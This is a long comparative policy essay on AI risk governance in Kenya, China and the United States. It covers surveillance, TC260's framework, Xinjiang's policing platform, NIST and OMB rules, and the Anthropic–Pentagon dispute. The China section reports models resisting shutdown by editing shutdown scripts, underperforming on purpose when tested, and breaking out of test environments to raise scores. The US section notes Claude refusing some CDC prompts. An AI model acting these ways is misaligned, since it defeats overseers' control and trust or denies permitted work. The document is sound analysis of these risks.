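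The best technical evidence concerns spyware. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had installed FlexiSPY, a commercial program that can monitor messages and calls, on filmmakers' devices in May 2025 while the devices were in police custody. Police had arrested the filmmakers over a BBC documentary about the killings at parliament.

Court records also show that prosecutors charged Rose Njeri, a software developer, under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act after she built a web page that let people email objections to the 2025 finance bill. A magistrate threw the case out. The AI strategy lists that Act among the laws that already give Kenyans some redress for misuse of AI.

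Other claims remain disputed. In October 2024 the *Daily Nation* reported that security agencies had almost unrestricted access to the call and location records of Safaricom's customers and used them to track and capture suspects. Safaricom denied this and said it shared data only when the law required it. In 2025 Amnesty International published interviews with young activists who described smear campaigns, threats and suspected phone tracking. Some women said people had circulated AI-generated pornographic images of them. One man told Amnesty he had been paid to push pro-government messages. The interviews are good evidence of the abuse but weaker evidence of who ordered it.

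Activists also suspect that police run facial recognition on footage of protests. Safaricom built the police a network of about 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa in the 2010s, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it is based mainly on what police are able to do.

Little of the documented surveillance involves AI. An assessment designed for AI systems would probably not cover spyware or location records. The Data Protection Act covers all personal data but exempts processing necessary for national security. A protester who believes an agency has tracked her phone would have to rely mainly on the constitution.

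### A bill, a draft policy and a Cabinet committee

In February 2026 the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, according to iAfrica. The same month Senator Karen Nyamu published an Artificial Intelligence Bill that would have turned several of the strategy's goals into law. According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), it would have:

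- created an AI Commissioner to audit systems, investigate complaints and issue fines;
- required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those used in security and public administration, to assess the effects on human rights before use;
- had the Commissioner review those assessments for public-sector systems and keep a public register of high-risk systems;
- made it a crime to use AI in the public sector in breach of the law and to the detriment of people's rights, with up to two years in prison or a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $39,000).

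The bill dealt with institutional misuse more directly than the strategy, but it had weaknesses. The president could remove the Commissioner for "incompetence" on a minister's recommendation, which might discourage the Commissioner from investigating the police. Systems of "unacceptable risk" would be illegal "except in circumstances prescribed by regulations", which a minister would write. Companies would have had to assess how many jobs their AI might displace, but the digest mentions no protection for the people who label its data.

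The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. It considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

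The ministry had published a draft of that national policy in July and given the public two weeks to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*. It said the draft would create new safeguards for citizens' data (Ogada, 2026, *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*). The draft would spread reforms across existing laws, according to the lawyers Issaias and Khaoma in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*. That could work well for data workers, whose problems belong in employment law. Kenya still has no AI law, but the Kenya Bureau of Standards has separately drafted a code of practice for AI.

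### A strategy before a law

The case for starting with a strategy is that Kenya's AI industry consists largely of small companies that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care and lending. Ngugi accepts that heavy compliance costs could drive them out of the market. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, worries that rules meant for billion-dollar companies could catch a student who writes code with AI. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, argues that flexible principles suit an early stage better than detailed legislation. Among the people consulted on the strategy, some survey respondents wanted AI to develop before the government regulated it, and others wanted clear laws from the outset.

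The African Union took a similar approach in its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2024. The strategy, which is not binding, encourages governments to set up national AI councils, certify systems and test them before use. It also serves as a template for countries with no AI rules of their own.

African researchers have criticised both the content of such strategies and the assumptions behind them. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), by the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, argues that foreign technology companies gain power over African societies by controlling their digital infrastructure, while describing this as help for the poor. Kenya's drafters share this concern, but they mostly propose building a Kenyan AI industry. A Kenyan lender or ministry could still extract data from poor people as thoroughly as a foreign company.

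*A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Muchiri, 2025) similarly argues that the strategy treats local communities as sources of data and passive consumers, although they create and look after the knowledge that AI developers want. Muchiri proposes recognising communal ownership under customary law as well as intellectual property, and points out that exclusive rights over a collection of African languages have already held back research. The strategy lists "co-creation" among its principles and calls for indigenous knowledge in AI, but none of its projects lets a community refuse the use of its language recordings or claim a share of the profits.

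In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango wants institutions rather than algorithms to answer for decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. The Senate committee's reported objection concerns the burden on startups, which does not apply to public bodies such as a police force or an identity agency. Parliament could address that objection and still apply Monyango's principle by dropping the fines on small developers and keeping the bill's assessments, public register and penalties for public bodies.

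## China: flaws in the technology, abuse by users and effects on society

The AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main public list of AI risks, covers faulty systems, criminals, hostile states, job losses and AI that escapes human control. It is longer than India's or Kenya's list, and a standards committee has revised it every September since 2024. The framework isn't binding, but separate rules, some of them strict, bind companies while leaving the police wide exceptions.

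### The committee behind the framework

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) ranks the CAC above China's other regulators in these fields and reports that the framework's second version also drew on leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

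The official announcement of that version called it a "technical document", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The law professor Wen Yuheng says in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third version is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

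TC260's advice can quickly become compulsory. Four months after the first version, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

An earlier TC260 document, published in February 2024, set security requirements for chatbots and other generative AI. It was not law, but in practice companies used it to pass the security assessment and register with the CAC, which they had to do before launching a chatbot for the public. Among other things, it requires developers to compile a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The first category of risk it lists is content that violates "core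 socialist values", starting with incitement to subvert state power.

A chatbot that accurately described how the army suppressed the 1989 protests around Tiananmen Square would probably fail such a test. As Leveson points out, failure is always relative to requirements. If the requirement is censorship, making a model more reliable makes it better at censoring, and treating risk as component failure ends up serving the institution.

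### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added a third class, "derivative" risks, which are AI's wider effects on society and the environment. Version 3.0 (2026) keeps the three classes and updates the risks within them. The examples below come from all three versions, and the last column uses this comparison's terms.

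| Class | Examples | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Opaque reasoning, bias, invented facts, poisoned training data, models that resist shutdown, foreign restrictions on chips | Mostly component failure, with some outsider misuse |
| Application | Automated cyberattacks, help with building weapons, fake news, leaked secrets, AI agents that exceed their permissions | Mostly outsider misuse and component failure |
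| Derivative | Job losses, energy use, weaker independent learning, AI that escapes human control | Mostly structural risk |

Several entries have changed substantially over the three versions. In 2024 TC260 said only that AI might transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and make the social order harder to maintain. A year later it warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

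In the second version, TC260 also began to discuss open models, which anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer call this China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open models. A defect in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". TC260's technical remedy was to assess inherited defects more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer reasonably find unsatisfying. A criminal who retrains a model has no reason to submit it for assessment. In the third version, TC260 acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit rules that a single company has written.

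The first version warned that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second explained that models learn from broad datasets that include basic weapons knowledge, and that systems which look up documents while answering may help extremists find more. One proposed safeguard is to leave sensitive material out of the training data.

TC260 first treated loss of control as a hypothetical risk and now describes reported incidents. In 2024 it listed the risk last among the "ethical" risks, as something that might happen if AI copied itself, became self-aware and tried to seize power. The second version proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The third describes reports of models that refused to stop when told to, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script, and of models that deliberately performed worse when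 they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 now warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

Version 2.0 also introduced a method for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where an organisation applies the system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. A national police database would presumably get a high grade for its scale alone. But the grade determines which safety measures to take, so a police force could improve its encryption and backups and still watch the same people.

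Few official lists of AI risks are as broad as China's. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the second version, and the third adds sections on AI agents and robots. The EU's high-risk rules do not cover job losses, and India's guidelines cover most structural risks in a line or two.

### Where government bodies appear

In the first version, the Chinese government appears most often as a regulator that registers powerful systems, sets standards, shares information about threats and cooperates with other countries. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio, describes a similar division of work in the third version, in which the government writes the rules and monitors the risks while companies carry the main responsibility for safety.

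TC260 also treats government departments as users who need guidance. It advises them and operators of critical infrastructure to audit their systems, choose strong passwords and keep AI under human control. It also advises them to assess AI's long-term effects "to avoid technology abuse". That phrase is broad enough to cover a department's own abuse of the technology, but the department makes the assessment itself and doesn't have to show it to any outside body.

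The only harm that the 2024 text expressly attributes to government staff is that they may carelessly leak "work secrets" by typing internal data into a chatbot. It presents deliberate wrongdoing by states as coming from abroad. It describes "certain countries" cutting off the supply of chips, and unnamed actors using AI for "cognitive warfare" that interferes in other countries' affairs.

One passage nearly describes misuse by domestic institutions. In it, TC260 warns that AI can analyse people's behaviour, social status and personalities, "labeling and categorizing groups of people to treat them discriminatingly". TC260 doesn't specify who might do this, so it could be an insurer or a police force. Its technical remedies are filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region and other traits. These would help an insurer that discriminated by accident,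 but they wouldn't stop an agency that had already chosen which groups to discriminate against.

Senior officials put threats to the state first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, and warns that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee, who works at an American think tank, argues that the party's immediate worry is that AI will weaken its control over information, data and social order. The order of Chen's list supports her argument, although TC260's growing attention to loss of control suggests that the technical experts also have other worries.

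### Rules that restrain companies

China's binding rules address institutional misuse when the institution is a company. The best example is the regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which covers software that ranks posts, sets prices for individual users or assigns work.

Food delivery shows why such rules were needed. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery platforms kept shortening the time their software allowed for each order. Riders ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness. The software had correctly learned that riders could go faster, so more accurate predictions would have increased the pressure. The 2022 rules require platforms to protect riders' pay and rest when designing the algorithms that assign orders, calculate wages and impose penalties. In late 2024 the CAC and other regulators began a campaign against abusive algorithms,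 and Meituan, the largest delivery platform, later said it would stop docking riders' pay for late deliveries.

Under the same rules, a shop may not use a customer's habits to charge her an unreasonably different price. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not design algorithms to make people addicted or lead them to overspend. Fines cannot exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but regulators can also stop a service from posting new content.

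Platforms also have political duties. They must promote "mainstream" values, and those that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the CAC. Sheehan and Singer judge that the core purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. Even so, the rule on pay benefits delivery riders.

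AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a final regulation on AI companions that continues in this direction. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. AI companions, too, can cause harm when they work as their makers intended.

People have also won court cases against companies. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told season-ticket holders that they would need a face scan to enter. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and fingerprints and to pay him 1,038 yuan for his travel costs and the lost benefit of his contract.

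National measures on facial recognition, issued jointly by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation that uses the technology needs a specific purpose and must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand. It cannot make a face scan the only option if another way of checking identity would work as well, so a landlord generally has to offer tenants an alternative such as a key card. Anyone who stores the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The measures exempt research and the training of algorithms, so the duties fall almost entirely on deployers, whereas the EU's high-risk rules place most duties on developers.

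### Exceptions for public security

The police issued these measures together with the internet regulator, and the measures restrict the police less than they restrict other organisations. Facial recognition can be installed in public places only if it is necessary for public security. This prevents a shopping centre from using it to recognise its richest customers, but a police force can describe nearly all its work as public security.

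Most of the other exceptions come from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which covers state bodies but treats them differently.

| Protection | Companies | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually necessary | Unnecessary when they perform a duty set by law |
| Notice | Required, with few exceptions | They can withhold it if it would obstruct their work or the law requires secrecy |
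| Limit on purpose | A specific purpose and sufficient necessity | Whatever their legal duties require |
| Penalty for serious breaches | Up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual turnover | A superior body orders a correction and may discipline officials |

The law confines state bodies to what their duties require, but it relies on their superiors to enforce that limit. If a county police force collects too much data, the matter goes to a higher authority, which may have ordered the collection. India's data-protection law has a similar gap, but Indians can take fundamental-rights claims directly to the Supreme Court, whereas Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional.

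### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live, began using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in about 2016. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for officials to investigate. The state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation supplied the system.

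In *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) examined the mobile app that officials used with the platform. The organisation obtained a copy and asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it, or work out from the finished program what it does. Researchers then compared the app's forms and instructions with official documents and with their interviews with people from the region.

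The app had three main functions. Officials used it to enter personal details, down to a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and to report behaviour or circumstances that seemed suspicious. It also sent them orders to investigate people the platform had flagged, and they had to record what they found. Officials had to look out for 36 types of people. Suspicious conduct included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom socialising with neighbours. The app also checked phones for 51 internet tools it treated as suspect, including WhatsApp.

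This method gives strong evidence of what the police asked officials to look for, but weaker evidence of how the central system selected people, because the researchers had access to the app and not the servers. Human Rights Watch also corrected the part of its report that linked the facial recognition company Megvii to the app. The Megvii code in the app did not work, and Human Rights Watch withdrew the suggestion that the company had collaborated.

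According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was on the list because a sister abroad had phoned her four times in a month.

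Much of the harm would have occurred even if the system had made no mistakes. An error-free system would have found every WhatsApp user in the region, and the woman in Aksu really had received those calls. Many of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple conditional statements, such as an alert when a driver was not the car's registered owner. The platform therefore needed little advanced AI, although AI could have applied the same rules to far more data.

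The Chinese government rejects these accounts. Its embassy in London called the documents leaked in 2019 "pure fabrication". In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China replied that the assessment rested on disinformation and that its counter-terrorism measures were lawful. It also said that cameras in public places protect everyone and target no ethnic group. Officials describe the camps as vocational training centres that had released all their students by the end of 2019, and say the region has had no terrorist attack since 2016.

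The region had suffered earlier attacks, including a bombing in May 2014 that killed 39 people at a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital. Any government would have searched hard for the bombers' associates. But the reply defends surveillance in general, and hardly anyone disputes that surveillance can be legitimate. It doesn't explain why calls from a sister are a reason to detain someone. The number of people flagged in one week also seems too large for a search for a small group of attackers.

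The framework would have added little protection even if it had existed in 2016. Its warning about labelling groups of people fits the platform closely, but its remedies are designed for accidental discrimination, and its advice to government departments would have left the assessment to the police. The 2022 algorithm rules cover internet services, not police databases. The data-protection law would probably have allowed the collection too, because a 2017 regional regulation against extremism listed "abnormal" beards and face veils among its signs, which made searching for them part of officials' legal duties. People in the camps had no trial at which they could challenge this.

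### Plans for a law

China still has no general AI law. Scholars have published three model versions, and AI Safety in China reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law includes a clause on AI. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up legislation. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the planned law is to cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and new safety standards are to apply from development to deployment. The government also plans to monitor AI's effect on jobs and protect workers who lose them, which would make a public body responsible for at least one of the derivative risks.

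The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay imposes no legal duties, but officials across the country read *Qiushi* to learn the party's priorities, so the warning may influence the people drafting the law more than another technical report would.

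Xi Jinping has also said that AI must stay under human control, and Lee asks whose control he means. In Xinjiang, people were in control throughout: officers investigated the names that the platform produced, and officials decided whom to send to the camps. A law requiring a human to make the final decision would have changed almost nothing there. The reported plans mention important uses of AI, which could include policing, but no limits on how the police may use it.

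## The United States: trustworthy systems, foreign adversaries and government use

Like China, the United States has no general AI law. The federal government relies on a voluntary framework, presidential orders and instructions to its own agencies, many of which it rewrote after the change of president in January 2025. In most of these documents, the danger comes from unreliable systems or foreign adversaries. One set of instructions covers what federal agencies do to people with AI, but it excludes national-security systems. In 2026 the Department of Defense and one of its AI suppliers fought over two uses of AI that largely fall under this exclusion.

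### The NIST framework

The best-known American account of AI risk is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework 1.0* (Tabassi, 2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal agency that develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate companies. The framework describes itself as voluntary, "rights-preserving" and usable in any sector.

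NIST sorts harms into three groups:

- Harm to people includes damage to someone's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a group, and damage to democratic participation.
- Harm to an organisation includes disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation.
- Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment.

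The first group is broad enough for institutional misuse, since an accurate system can still damage people's rights.

To reduce these harms, NIST asks organisations to make their systems trustworthy, and its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of such systems. A system should work accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, and withstand attacks and faults. Someone should be accountable for it and transparent about it, and people should be able to understand how and why it produces its results. It should also protect privacy and keep harmful bias under control.

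The work falls under four functions. Suppose a police force wants software that searches social media for threats. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible and sets policies. Under "map", it describes the purpose, the setting, the relevant laws and the people the software may affect. Under "measure", it tests the software, for instance for false alarms about particular groups. Under "manage", it ranks the risks, acts on them and decides whether to go ahead.

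The "map" and "manage" functions consider how an AI system is used as well as the technology itself. NIST calls AI systems socio-technical, meaning that risk also depends on who operates them and in what social setting, and it addresses deployers as well as developers. A conscientious police force could find during "map" that the software would mostly collect lawful political opinions, and drop the project.

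A less conscientious police force could record "find the organisers of demonstrations" as the system's purpose and still follow the rest of the framework. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, including risk to other people. NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI wouldn't stop the force either, since most of them are properties of the system, and software that finds organisers reliably, securely and without racial bias has most of them. Privacy is a partial exception because NIST defines it to include freedom from intrusion, but an organisation that wants to intrude has no duty to follow the framework.

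In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which covers twelve risks. Several are component failures, such as invented facts, harmful bias and weak security. Others mainly involve outsiders who might use a model to help build weapons, spread disinformation or make abusive images. The environmental impact of computing is a structural risk. The privacy entry covers leaks and "unauthorized" use of personal data. The word "unauthorized" causes the same difficulty here as in Kenya's strategy.

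The State Department came closer to addressing institutional misuse in a separate guide to AI and human rights, also voluntary, which NIST (2025) describes as written for governments as well as companies and civil society. State laws can give such documents some legal force. Texas's AI law, for example, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the generative-AI profile. The same law bans social scoring by government bodies in Texas but does not bind federal agencies.

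### From civil rights to ideological bias

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined several views of AI risk. It required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it told agencies to protect workers and tackle algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

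The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. NIST says a revised version is in progress. The edits may affect more than vocabulary, because one passage under "govern" asks organisations to have a diverse team inform decisions about risk. It is one of the few parts of the framework that deal with who makes those decisions. If an organisation's managers all belong to one group, they may not notice how its software affects other groups.

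The plan also told agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". The worry is reasonable, because a company that secretly tilted a chatbot towards its owner's politics would be misusing its power over millions of users, even though the chatbot worked as intended. But somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, and here the buyer is a government with its own political views. China's chatbot standard raises the same problem much more severely, because it restricts what the public can use, while the American rule applies to what agencies buy.

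For national security, the plan gave a centre within NIST the job of evaluating advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also called for evaluations of foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities and, in Chinese models, for the Communist Party's talking points. These risks come mostly from outsiders, and testing suits them well. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but not whether an American agency ought to read Americans' messages.

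In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. The law would protect children, override state laws that burden AI development, and leave enforcement to existing regulators rather than a new agency. It would also stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and let Americans seek redress if it did. The proposal on government pressure treats the state as a possible wrongdoer, but it concerns speech and not surveillance. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. Meanwhile, California's law on frontier developers is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

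### Rules for federal agencies

The main federal rules on institutional use come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of it.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. As Mondaq reports, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. ML Strategies lists civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, health, and access to education, housing, credit, jobs and public programmes among the areas covered. Before and during such uses, an agency must:

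- test the system before deploying it, and monitor it afterwards;
- complete an impact assessment, including effects on privacy and civil liberties;
- train the staff who use it and keep a human accountable for it;
- offer people a way to appeal against AI-enabled decisions;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer, who can grant one if a required practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and, as Hunton notes, publish them with a justification.

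These are real duties on a deployer, and the right of appeal could help even where the software is accurate. But the agency mostly judges itself, which weakens these duties. It could also argue, as the Dutch tax administration might have, that its model was not the "principal basis" for a decision because the model only selected the file and an official made the decision.

According to the law firm Covington (2025), OMB dropped the earlier memorandum's requirements that agencies assess effects on equity, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions, and provide a way to opt out. Losing the notice requirement probably matters most for remedies, because people rarely appeal against a decision when they don't know that AI played a part in it.

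In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas, and to cancel visas. This use would appear to be high-impact. Testing could show how often the software misclassified a joke or a news link, but it would not help a student whose lawful opinions the software had classified correctly. An impact assessment might record the effect on free speech, but the department would decide whether that effect was acceptable.

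M-25-21 does not cover AI in national-security systems, which federal law defines to include systems for intelligence activities, for commanding military forces, and for equipment integral to a weapon. OMB's earlier memorandum also excluded them, because the order behind it reserved them for a separate presidential memorandum (OMB, 2024). President Biden issued that memorandum in October 2024, with a framework that forbade agencies to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights. But a president can change such a document without Congress, and much of it depends on the agencies' own compliance.

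### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in 2024. Anthropic allowed them uses that it denies to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software and couldn't see what the Department typed into the model. While the limits were in place, the Department gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute then developed quickly:

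- In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.
- On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.
- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.
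- On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Six days later the company sued in two courts.

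Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake would be. That is a component-failure objection, and a more reliable model might remove it. On surveillance he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This objection would apply even to a system that made no errors, because it could still compile a file on every American. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and he told the Department that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "failure modes", not from second-guessing its operations. In a public essay that January he had been blunter and called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies".

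The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But the Department rejected a supplier's right to decide on such uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

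A commander could reasonably worry about having to call a company during an operation. Limits built into a model can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

Other evidence weakens the claim that the Department feared sabotage. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, which makes little sense if he thought the company would sabotage its software.

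### Two courts and two supply-chain laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and a different court reviewed his use of each. Congress passed the older one in 2010 to protect military systems from attacks through their suppliers. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the danger more broadly. A district court in California and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached nearly opposite conclusions.

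| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 statute, the Constitution and administrative law | The 2018 statute and the Constitution |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may covertly sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate against Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
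| Notice and a hearing | Anthropic should have had them first | Having them afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Department, by two votes to one |

The district judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had changed its argument. It had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it, the government argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin replied that many suppliers could do that with an update, and that the Department tests each new model before using it. She also struck down the order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

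According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old models forever. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. This reasoning is the stronger version of the government's case, because a military that depends on a company's next model also depends, to some degree, on that company's values. But the same is true of any supplier whose models the military needs, including one that accepts every clause the Department proposes.

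At the hearing in May, two of the judges had already treated the model itself as part of the danger. Gregory Katsas called it "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it a "black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The disagreement over how the military may use the model thus became partly about whether the model worked. In her dissent, Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law targets deception and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

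The two judgments can both stand because they apply different statutes, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains. As of September, the Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive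 since 2018.

### Limits that exist only in a contract

Both courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help, and neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The federal AI rules don't answer that question either, because the NIST framework is voluntary and M-25-21 excludes intelligence systems and weapons. M-25-21 would still cover the Department's other high-impact uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job.

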